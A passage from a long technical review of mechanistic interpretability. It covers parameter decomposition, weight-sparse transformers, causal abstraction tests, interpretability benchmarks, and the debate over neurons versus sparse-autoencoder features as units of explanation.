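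Any vector, even a random one, produces a list of top tokens. A neuron's list is evidence about the neuron only if its tokens are more closely related, or have more extreme scores, than those of random vectors. The scores also need to be compared with the average over the vocabulary. If a neuron adds 5 to every logit, the softmax probabilities don't change, so its score of 5 for "rain" doesn't make "rain" more likely.

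A neuron's weights can also be misleading because its effect depends on the sign of its activation. The "again" neuron in OLMo-7B, for example, usually lowers the logit of "again", although its weights suggest that it raises it.

In early and middle layers, an output vector may matter mainly for its effect on later components, which a list of tokens doesn't show. Elhage and colleagues mention neurons whose output vectors point almost opposite to their input vectors. Such a neuron may only be erasing information about Paris that later layers no longer use, though its list of tokens might make it seem to suppress the word "Paris".

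### Splitting the weights into simple parts

Heads and neurons may themselves be the wrong units. Parameter decomposition looks for better ones in the weights, instead of in activations as a sparse autoencoder does. The most developed version comes from the interpretability company Goodfire, where Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum:

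W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ

Each term, called a subcomponent, takes the dot product of its input with v and multiplies u by the result. A small remainder makes the sum exactly equal to W. There are infinitely many such sums, so the method searches for one in which the model needs as few subcomponents as possible on any given token.

A second network estimates each subcomponent's importance at each token as a number g from 0 to 1. The researchers then multiply the subcomponent by a number m between g and 1, and require the model's output to stay nearly the same. A subcomponent with g = 0 can therefore be present, absent or anywhere in between. Because they can't try every combination of multipliers, they train with random ones and with ones that an optimiser has chosen to change the output as much as possible.

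Unimportant subcomponents must be removable in any combination. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as important. Without this requirement, the method could also create a separate subcomponent for every training text, and each would reproduce the right output on its own text without explaining how the model works.

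Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use, and an average of 205 of them were important at any one token. Giving the method up to four times as much capacity did not increase the number in use, whereas transcoders with larger dictionaries split their features into narrower ones. This is an advantage over features if the aim is to find parts of the model that don't depend on the experimenter's settings.

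The study also casts doubt on heads as units of explanation. One head in the second layer puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so researchers would normally call it a previous-token head. But the decomposition found a pair of subcomponents, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix, that direct attention to recent tokens in most of the layer's heads. Ablating the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. The previous-token head is therefore only the most visible part of a mechanism that several heads share.

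The requirement about combinations made a large difference for circuits. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A circuit of six subcomponents gives it 0.895 when everything else is off. But when an optimiser adjusted how far the other subcomponents were switched back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A circuit selected to withstand such changes needed 150 subcomponents, and even then the probability could fall to 0.443. The six are enough to produce "her", but the model's calculation also involves many parts that promote or suppress other words. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem in much of the earlier work on circuits, where researchers tested only one way of removing the rest of the model.

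It is unclear how strict this test should be. An optimiser can combine many tiny, irrelevant effects into a large one, so requiring complete robustness might rule out good decompositions. This decomposition is far from completely robust. The KL divergence between the altered and original outputs, which is 0 for identical predictions, was 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps and 25 after 160. Using only the important subcomponents, the model predicted text about as well as it had after roughly a tenth of its training.

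The computation required is a further obstacle. In the first version of parameter decomposition, every part was as large as the whole model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) solved this problem by splitting each matrix separately. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) reduce the computation further by decomposing only what a model uses on chosen inputs and leaving everything else in one large part. They extracted the part of a four-block model that handles CSS, the language for styling web pages, with about 7% of the computation used for the model's published decomposition.

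### Models trained with few weights

Another approach is to train a model whose weights are easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted code equally well.

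One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP layer, one neuron has a positive activation on both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as a key and the second's as a value, so it attends to the opening mark and copies its type. The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them.

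A second circuit shows the benefit of knowing a mechanism as well as its activations. The model determines whether a list of numbers needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checking whether the average is high enough. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 in 10 tokens, but only 0.05 in 40 tokens. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close only one of the two brackets in long lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

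Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether single weights have describable roles. For each weight, a language model wrote a rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". The researchers then set the weight to zero everywhere except where the rule applied, and checked that the tested model's predictions recovered. They also did the reverse, to catch rules that were too broad. On new text, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero MLP weights they sampled in two sparse models had a rule that reliably passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training makes more weights describable, but most of the nonzero weights still have no short description.

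Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. They have also found it hard to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. As a partial remedy, they trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became more likely to write the other mark. This is early evidence, from a task chosen for its simplicity, that the two models work alike.

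### Where a fact is and where to edit it

If an activation claim locates a behaviour correctly, one might expect changing the weights there to be the best way to change the behaviour. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested this for facts. Causal tracing is activation patching with noise added to the subject of the prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower". Restoring the original activations recovers "Paris" better at some layers than others, and the layers where it works best seem to be where the model stores the fact. Other methods edit the weights of a chosen layer so that the model gives a different answer.

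The tracing results were barely related to how well edits worked. Once the researchers accounted for which layer they had edited, the tracing results explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation in edit success. The relationship was strongest when the edit had to work on the same noisy input that tracing uses. Editing five layers instead of one made little difference.

A two-step calculation shows why this can happen without any mistake in the tracing. Suppose h = 2x and y = 3h, so that y is 6 when x is 1. Restoring h after corrupting x brings back the right output, which correctly shows that h carries the information. To make y 12 instead, we can change the 2 to a 4 or the 3 to a 6, and both work equally well. Tracing identifies which value mattered on this input, but not which weight to change. The choice between the two edits depends on what else uses h, and therefore on other inputs.

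A claim about a layer's activations is weak evidence that the layer's weights store a particular fact. To establish that they do, researchers would have to change the weights and test the model on many prompts, including some where the output should stay the same.

Methods that start from the weights have had some success with such edits. In a model with 12 blocks, Vigouroux and Sharkey removed and rewired memorised sequences with negligible effects on other inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They redirected its output towards the letter "o", and the model then predicted surprised faces. But they had chosen an unusually easy case, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

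### What weights leave open

For any given input, the weights completely determine the model's probabilities, but a component's role also depends on which inputs the model receives, and the weights do not determine that. Suppose a neuron is active only when a text is both French and about law. If all the French text the model receives is about law, the neuron is in practice a detector of French. If none of it is, the same neuron, with the same weights, is never active and explains nothing.

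Superposition also makes weights harder to interpret. When a model stores three concepts in directions 120 degrees apart, a neuron that reads one of them also has a weight of −0.5 to each of the others, even if the concepts never occur together. From the weights alone, these accidental connections look like real ones. Gao and colleagues note that the connections between transcoder features are too noisy to give a clear circuit, so researchers have to calculate contributions prompt by prompt.

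Most of the methods above use text at some point. Bushnaq and colleagues train their estimates of importance on text, and need recorded activations even to tell whether a query and a key subcomponent attract or repel attention. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim test when a weight matters by removing it and running the model. Gao and colleagues hope that someone could work out the quotation-mark circuit, which has 41 connections, from the weights alone, but they doubt this for the bracket circuit, whose main parts have 283 connections.

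Even when the weights show clearly what a head would do, as they do for an induction head, whether it does anything depends on the text. If the current token has not occurred before, the induction head attends to the first token and adds almost nothing.

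## Checking a component's assigned role against a known or proposed computation

Removing a component can show that it matters to an output, but the result may fit several accounts of what the component does. Hu and colleagues call this the gap between causal relevance and causal role. Suppose a model gets 17 + 25 wrong when we ablate a few neurons. The neurons might signal that a 1 has to be carried because the ones digits add up to more than 9, or they might store the tens digit of the answer or the second number. All three accounts predict a wrong answer. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation the component supposedly performs and using it to predict what an intervention should change and what it should leave the same.

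Swapping in activations from a well-chosen second input can distinguish between the accounts. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), uses the sum 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If the neurons hold the carried 1, copying their activations from this sum into a run on 17 + 25 should make the model answer 32. If they hold the tens digit of the answer, the model should answer 72, and if they hold the second number, 64.

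### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction turns this kind of test into a general procedure:

1. Write the proposed computation as a set of variables, each with a function that sets its value from the values of others.
2. Assign each variable a part of the network, with a rule for reading the variable's value from the activations there.
3. Run the network on one input, but copy in the activations of one assigned part from a run on a second input.
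4. Make the same swap in the proposal. Calculate the variable's value on the second input, insert it into the calculation for the first, and work out the answer.
5. Compare the two answers, and repeat with many pairs of inputs.

The third step, called an interchange intervention, is activation patching. The fourth step makes this a test of the component's role by predicting a particular answer for every swap, including those that should change nothing. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the model's answer matches the predicted one.

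A proposal is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every swap s in the network and the matching swap s* in the proposal,

t(network run with s) = proposal run with s*

where t translates the network's activations into values of the proposal's variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that such a match does not by itself establish where in the network each variable is. For that, every variable needs its own part of the network, with no overlaps.

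Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to show how this works. Given two pairs of objects, the network must decide whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) matches the relation within the second. Psychologists have used this task to study abstract thought in infants and animals. The proposed computation is the circuit from earlier, where B₁ now records whether the first two objects are the same (1) or different (0), B₂ does so for the last two, and C is the answer.

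The network's first layer has two neurons for each pair:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

With a = h₁ + h₂ and b = h₃ + h₄, the remaining layers calculate

y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

and the answer is yes if y is 0. On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the first two objects differ and the last two are the same. The first neuron's activation is 1 and the other three are 0, so y is 0.01 and the answer is no.

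The proposal assigns B₁ to the first two neurons together. We can swap activations into the run on (1, 0, 1, 1) to test this assignment and the alternatives in which only one of the two neurons carries B₁.

| Source of the swapped activations | Predicted answer | Swap both neurons | Swap only h₁ | Swap only h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 1), first pair the same | Yes | Yes | Yes | No (wrong) |
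| (0, 1, 1, 1), first pair different | No | No | Yes (wrong) | No |

In the second row, B₁ is 0 on both inputs, so the swap should not change the answer. But h₁ is 0 on (0, 1, 1, 1), and if we copy in only this value, both neurons are 0, as they are when the objects are the same. Swapping only h₂ passes this test but fails the one in the first row. Both neurons affect the answer, and each passes one of the tests when swapped alone, but only the two together carry B₁.

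The 16 possible inputs form 256 ordered pairs. Swapping both neurons gives the predicted answer for every pair, while swapping either one alone gives it for 69% of them. Swapping nothing gives it for half, because B₁ often has the same value on both inputs. The 69% is therefore only a modest improvement over swapping nothing, and it doesn't mean that h₁ is nearly the right part.

Trained networks rarely match a proposed computation perfectly. If a network gives the wrong answer for one odd pair of objects, we can keep the simple proposal and say that the network misrepresents the two objects as the same. Or we can add the exception to the proposal, which then matches the network perfectly but no longer counts the answer as a mistake. Geiger and colleagues think the simpler proposal may explain more, for example if it predicts new cases better.

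A proposed computation also describes how components work together, which testing them one at a time may miss. Hu and colleagues give an example from the motor cortex of mice, where both halves of the brain show activity that prepares the next movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its preparatory activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. This suggests that either half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing one half alone would not have established.

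### When no set of neurons carries the variable

Geiger and colleagues report that researchers could not find sets of neurons that served as B₁ and B₂ in a network trained on the same-or-different task. After rotating the axes of a layer's activations, they could find sets of coordinates that did. Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation. Let h be the layer's activations and R a rotation matrix. We calculate Rh for both inputs, copy the first few entries from one to the other, and rotate back. Training adjusts R so that the network's answers after these swaps match those of the proposed computation as often as possible.

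If this works, the variable corresponds to a few directions in the layer's activation space, and an explanation that names a single neuron would be wrong. But the training searches for directions that pass the same test we use to judge them.

### Causal scrubbing

In 2022 Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed a related test, causal scrubbing. It replaces activations only in ways that should not matter if the proposal is right, then checks how well the model still does its task. In the hand-built network, the first two objects should matter only through whether they are the same. Replacing both neurons' activations on (1, 0, 1, 1) with those from (0, 1, 1, 1) should therefore leave the answer unchanged, and it does. Any part of the model that the proposal leaves out can take its activations from any input.

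Suppose someone proposes that h₁ alone carries B₁ and that h₂ is irrelevant. We can test this by replacing the value of h₂ on (0, 0, 1, 1) with its value on (0, 1, 1, 1). This changes the answer from yes to no, so the proposal is wrong.

How much we learn from a good result depends on how much the proposal allows us to replace. A proposal that every activation matters in full detail allows no replacements, so the model's performance cannot fall, but such a proposal explains nothing. Interchange interventions have an advantage here because they also test whether changing a variable's value changes the answer in the predicted way.

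### Whether any network can match any proposal

Causal abstraction does not itself require that the mapping between network and proposal be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if we allow any reversible mapping, almost any network can match any algorithm. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
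- every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart;
- every answer can be produced from some setting of each layer;
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the problem arises when we translate the new values back into activations after a swap. Since some setting of the layer produces each answer, the mapping can send every combination of swapped values to a setting that gives the answer the algorithm requires. The network then appears to follow the algorithm even though the mapping is doing the computation. Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar objection to early theories of computation, arguing that with a loose enough mapping from physical states to program states, almost anything runs almost any program.

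Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such mappings in practice. On the same-or-different task, rotations matched the equality variables well in the early layers of a trained network but much less well in the third layer. With a flexible non-linear mapping, this difference disappeared, so the results no longer gave evidence about where the network computes the variables. A non-linear mapping still reached over 80% accuracy in a network with random weights.

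The results for language models were more extreme. The task was to name the indirect object, as in the sentences about Mary and John. The proposed algorithm had one variable, for whether the names appeared in the order "A and B … A" or "A and B … B". Non-linear mappings reached 100% on untrained Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million weights. These models could not do the task, so they did not even meet the last assumption of the proof.

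One reply is to restrict the mapping, usually to rotations. In the 410-million-weight model, rotations became more accurate during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas the most flexible mapping was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues think this intuitively favours rotations but say they cannot justify the intuition formally. But rotations sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, which suggests that they too can learn part of it. Restricting the mapping could also exclude real variables. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store them in a way that no rotation separates, although Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model.

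Geiger and colleagues instead accept that the network implements the algorithm under the complicated mapping, but deny that this explains much. They argue that even a complicated mapping would be enough if we only wanted to control one fixed behaviour, but we usually want to predict what the system will do in new cases. A child who compares pairs of shapes and faces by working out B₁ and B₂ should also be able to compare arrows that point up or down. If the child can't, whatever encoded B₂ represented sameness only for faces.

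The experiments support this reply, though a weak test of generalisation isn't enough. Sutter and colleagues' mappings did well on new sentences if the names in them had appeared in training, but failed if they had not. Geiger and colleagues also cite Huang and others (2025), who used variables found with linear mappings to help predict how a model would behave on variants of a task. If the task is to say whether a price lies in some range, for example, a variant might give the price in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

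A third approach is to count the mapping as part of the explanation and prefer simple explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit to it raises

log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data. A flexible mapping that we can adjust to fit any algorithm would do badly by this standard, but the result depends on how we measure complexity, and they list several measures that may rank explanations differently.

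The objection is much weaker against claims about whole neurons or heads, because these involve no learned mapping. A researcher can still search for neurons that happen to pass, but in Sutter and colleagues' experiments such searches generally gave the lowest accuracy of the three kinds of mapping. For learned directions, as for autoencoder features, running the same search on a randomised copy of the model is a sensible control.

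### Networks with a known answer

We can check the methods on networks whose computation we already know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. It converts operations on single tokens into MLP blocks, and operations that combine information across tokens into attention heads. One program computes the share of characters so far that are "x", the task of the tiny transformer that Miller and colleagues used to compare kinds of ablation. In the compiled model, an MLP block marks each "x" with a 1, and a later head averages the marks. The residual stream has only 14 coordinates, one of which holds the marks and another the average.

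In a transformer compiled from a program, every variable has its own directions, so there is no superposition, and most of the weights are zero. A method that finds the right answer on such a model may therefore fail on an ordinary one. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made more realistic test cases by training 86 small transformers to carry out known computations, 85 of them taken from compiled programs. They chose which heads and MLP blocks should carry each variable, then trained each network until swapping the activations of those parts always had the predicted effect.

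Other heads and MLP blocks still affected the output, even though the assigned ones passed every swap. A perfect score in an interchange test therefore doesn't show that only the assigned parts affect the output. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for any change in the answer when an unassigned part was swapped, and this largely removed the extra effects.

However, swaps don't detect constant contributions, so an unassigned part can still make one, like the neuron that always adds 6 to the "rain" logit. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero, some unassigned parts had an effect. They accept that their known circuits may therefore not be entirely true, but note that researchers widely regard zero ablation as unreliable.

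They then tested five methods for finding circuits on 16 of the models, scoring how well each method separated connections in the true circuit from the rest. The best were automatic circuit discovery, which tries removing each connection in turn and drops those whose removal makes little difference, and attribution patching with integrated gradients. These two did not differ significantly. Plain attribution patching did poorly, possibly because the gradients in these models were very small. On these known circuits, automatic circuit discovery was clearly better than a method that learns which components to keep. It had not been clearly better in earlier comparisons, which relied on circuits that people had found by hand.

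### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark has one part on finding circuits and another on finding variables. It uses four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so the benchmark measures the faithfulness of proposed circuits. It also includes one small model with a known circuit for the indirect object task.

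The table gives some of the results. The first column gives the AUROC for separating the known circuit's connections from the others, where 0.5 is chance. The second column is for the same task in GPT-2 small. It gives the average gap between a circuit's faithfulness and the perfect score of 1, across circuits of different sizes, so lower is better.

| Method | Known circuit recovered (AUROC) | Faithfulness gap in GPT-2 small |
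|---|---|---|
| Activation patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching, values from another prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, mean values | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Activation patching of each connection gave the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small, but on the known circuit it did worse than random scores. Attribution patching with mean values did the reverse. So we can't assume that the method with the most faithful circuits is also best at finding the true one. This doesn't prove that faithfulness is misleading, because the columns cover different models and the first column depends on a single circuit.

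Mueller and colleagues give two possible reasons why activation patching did poorly. It is slow, so they used fewer examples, and it tests each connection separately, although removing several together may have a different effect. Automatic circuit discovery takes earlier removals into account, which may be why it did well in InterpBench.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a later competition with the same benchmark. Combining several scoring methods, or dropping connections whose effect changed sign between samples, made circuits more faithful in several cases, but there was no clear overall winner. None of the entries has a score on the known circuit, so we don't know whether their circuits also matched it more closely.

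The second part of the benchmark tests roles more directly. In the proposed computation for multiple-choice questions, the model first works out the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. Suppose one question has choices lettered A to D, and the right answer is D. Another has choices lettered M, N, P and Q, and the right answer is N, in second place. If we copy activations from the second question into the first, the model should answer "B" when those activations carry the position and "N" when they carry the letter.

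In Llama 3.1 8B, learned rotations made the model answer as the position variable predicts on 77% of swaps, averaged over layers, and 91% in the best layer. Choosing among ordinary coordinates of the activations gave 66%, choosing among SAE features 58%, and swapping the whole vector 46%. Across the benchmark, SAE features were generally no better than ordinary coordinates. (Mueller and colleagues call these coordinates neurons, but on this task they are coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so the result tells us little about MLP neurons.)

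Assigning variables to whole attention heads worked fairly well in one case. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues had found that four S-inhibition heads pass on both the position and the name of the repeated person. Mueller and colleagues tried every way of dividing these two variables between the heads. The best division assigned the position to three heads and the name to the fourth. Its predictions of the logit difference had mean squared errors of 2.45 for position and 2.82 for name. Using learned directions within the heads reduced the errors to 2.20 and 2.08, so the description of one head carrying the name and the others the position is only roughly right.

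The carried 1 in addition was the hardest variable to find. No method did better than chance on Gemma-2 2B, and learned rotations averaged 54% on Llama 3.1 8B. The models may add without such a variable, or they may store it in a form that rotations can't isolate.

More flexible methods might distinguish these possibilities, but the objection about mappings applies to them again. In the competition, two methods that added non-linear steps during training raised the average score for a city's continent in Llama from 75% to about 84%, with similar gains for its country and language. For the carried 1, the only non-linear method with a reported score got 53%, which was no improvement. Arad and colleagues warn that such methods may find variables that the model doesn't contain. A higher score on addition would therefore be good evidence of a carried 1 only if it held up on new kinds of sums and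 the same method failed on a model with random weights.

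## Neurons compared with learned features as units of explanation

In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, SAE features were generally no better than ordinary coordinates at isolating a proposed variable. Researchers had adopted features because neurons seemed uninterpretable, but results like this and several new studies of neurons have reopened the question of which unit to use in explanations.

### Why researchers turned to features

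Doubts about neurons as units of explanation began with image models. *Zoom In*, a 2020 study of Google's image classifier InceptionV1 by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, described a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a car feature that seemed to be spread over a set of unrelated dog neurons. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition*, published in September 2022, traced how polysemantic neurons arise in models small enough to understand fully, according to the summary on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread site.

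Superposition became the leading explanation for why single neurons respond to unrelated concepts, and it made neurons look like poor units to study. As Cammarata describes the reasoning, a network could combine unrelated concepts in many almost equally good ways, so we learn almost nothing from knowing which ones share a neuron. We would have to separate the concepts first.

Early studies of language models also found most neurons hard to interpret. Bricken and colleagues had a person rate the interpretability of neurons and sparse autoencoder (SAE) features from a one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it, while the median SAE feature scored 12. In OpenAI's project to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

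Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would separate the features that are mixed together in a network's neurons. *Methodological disaster zone* explains that the method assumes a network stores at least some of its features as directions that may overlap.

However, polysemantic neurons alone don't prove that assumption. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other ways they can arise. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two concepts with the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but the directions are at right angles, so the concepts don't interfere with each other and there is no superposition. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would separate them. Polysemantic neurons are therefore a reason to look at other directions, but not to look for more directions than there are neurons unless there is also superposition.

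### What goes wrong with features

A feature can split into several when the dictionary is larger. In the smallest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained, one feature was active on base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, three features were active on base64, one of them mainly on the digits. An explanation that names "the base64 feature" therefore refers to a feature of one dictionary, which may have no single counterpart in another.

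Absorption is harder to notice, because the feature keeps a sensible label but fails to activate on some inputs the label covers. David Chanin and colleagues, who named the problem, studied it with features for the first letter of a word. The penalty on active features is enough to cause absorption. Suppose the model's activations at the word "short" are s + d, where s and d are perpendicular unit vectors representing "begins with S" and the word itself.

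| Features in the dictionary | Active on "short" | Total activation |
|---|---|---|
| s and d | Both, at 1 each | 2 |
| s and (s + d)/√2 | Only the second, at √2 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the second has a smaller penalty, so training favours it. The "begins with S" feature is then active on other words that begin with S but not on "short". Someone who saw this might conclude that the model had no information about the first letter of "short", although the direction s is as present in the model's activations for "short" as for the other words.

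Features also leave out part of what the model computes. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that a model with one of the best autoencoders then available inserted at a single layer usually predicts text only about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Tracing a circuit of features requires autoencoders at several layers, which may make the predictions even worse.

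The usual way of reporting the error hides its size. Researchers often give the share of loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

Here L_model is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place, and L_zero is its loss when the layer's activations are all zero. If these losses were, for example, 2.0, 2.4 and 10, the autoencoder would recover 95% of the loss. The percentage is this high only because zeroing a whole layer is so destructive. For a good model, a loss of 2.4 is much worse than 2.0, since the last few tenths of improvement are the hardest to gain. Leo Gao, replying to Bushnaq, agreed that measuring against zeroed activations gives misleadingly big numbers.

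Patrick Leask and colleagues made the most direct case against treating features as a model's canonical units in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). A canonical set of units would be unique, complete, and made of parts that can't be divided further. To test for completeness, they moved features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some could replace a similar existing feature, but others improved the reconstruction when added, so they carried information that the smaller autoencoder had missed.

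To test whether features can be divided, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first one's features. It often rewrote a feature as a combination of broader ones. For example, it split a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". "An Einstein feature was active" and "features for scientists, Germany and famous people were active" might therefore describe the same activations, and the method gives no reason to prefer either description.

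Arora and colleagues point out that following learned features through a model's training also takes extra computation, because the dictionary has to change with the model. A neuron keeps its place in the architecture throughout, even if its role changes.

### What defenders of features reply

Few defenders dispute these findings, and they mostly argue that features can be useful without being canonical. Nanda thought Bushnaq's point about lost computation seemed true but was hard to quantify exactly, and still guessed that autoencoders could be a useful tool. Leask and colleagues themselves suggest that researchers either look for canonical units by other means or choose the dictionary size that suits their task.

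*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader shift at Google DeepMind, whose interpretability team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving safety problems directly. If the aim is to detect deception, a feature that does so reliably is valuable even if another dictionary would have split it into three. But this reply gives up the claim that matters most for explanation, that the model itself uses the feature, because a detector can work even when the model doesn't use the direction it reads.

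Another reply is that researchers can choose the better features. Dictionaries trained from different starting points often share fewer than half of their features, but *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) found that units that scored higher on its measure of stability also tended to have a more consistent meaning. The rank correlation was 0.71 across 40 combinations of dataset, model and autoencoder. Explanations that used only stable features would be more trustworthy but would leave more of the model unexplained.

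What a neuron does isn't constant across training runs either. If Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B again from a different starting point, neuron 8079 in layer 23 would probably do something else. But a given model has a fixed list of neurons, which is what we need to explain that model's answers.

Directions can also explain a model better than neurons do. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier, with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The principal components gave more complete explanations that were also easier to interpret. This is evidence against neurons as units of explanation, but only in one old image model. The comparison didn't use sparse autoencoders, so it isn't evidence for them.

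### Whether neurons can be described

The case for returning to neurons involves three questions: whether people can describe what a neuron does, whether a few neurons are enough to produce a behaviour, and whether knowing them explains anything complicated. A good answer to one may be little help in answering the others. Each pixel in a photograph can be described simply by its colour, but someone reading a list of a million colours wouldn't learn that the photograph shows a dog.

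Cammarata's October 2026 essay is mainly about description. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the classic examples of superposition were misinterpreted. In InceptionV1, the car feature spread over dog neurons was thought to be stored there for later neurons to recover. On re-examination, no later neuron reads that combination. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of this kind and now regards this one as ordinary generalisation.

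The neuron for cats and cars may have a different explanation. Cammarata thinks it responds to a V shape that cat faces and cars share, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review. If so, the neuron should also respond to a V shape that isn't part of a cat or car, and respond less to cats and cars when the shape is removed. Such explanations need these tests because, with enough effort, we can find something in common between almost any two pictures.

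The argument also rests on InceptionV1's last layer, which had seemed full of arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements that engineers had developed to help deep layers learn. Between 99% and 100% of the last layer's neurons then became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Small networks had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car. Superposition would instead predict that small networks combine unrelated things in the same neuron.

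Cammarata attributes most of the apparent polysemanticity that remains to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role branches out during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call this combination arbitrary, but the neuron's development during training explains it.

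Cammarata gives preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately as two "poles". Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns against relying on these figures because they depend on how weak an activation has to be to be ignored. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines.

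We can't attribute the difference between the 1.7% from 2023 and the 90% here to progress in the models. The tools are better, the models are different, describing each pole separately is easier, and the standard for "one job" is more generous. The more generous standard accounts for much of the difference, and a critic will ask which pairs of inputs would fail it if "iy" and "do it yourself" count as one job.

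*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* separates five things that people mean when they call a unit monosemantic. They may mean that it fires on a coherent set of inputs, that it reliably detects one concept, that a short description fits it, that it plays one causal role, or that it can't be split into smaller parts. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. For example, the Llama neuron that adds "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel doesn't fire on a coherent set of inputs, but it may well have a single causal role. By the paper's own definition, a unit is monosemantic if it corresponds to one causally relevant variable and dividing it further would not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. A short description is then a convenience for people and doesn't determine whether the unit is monosemantic.

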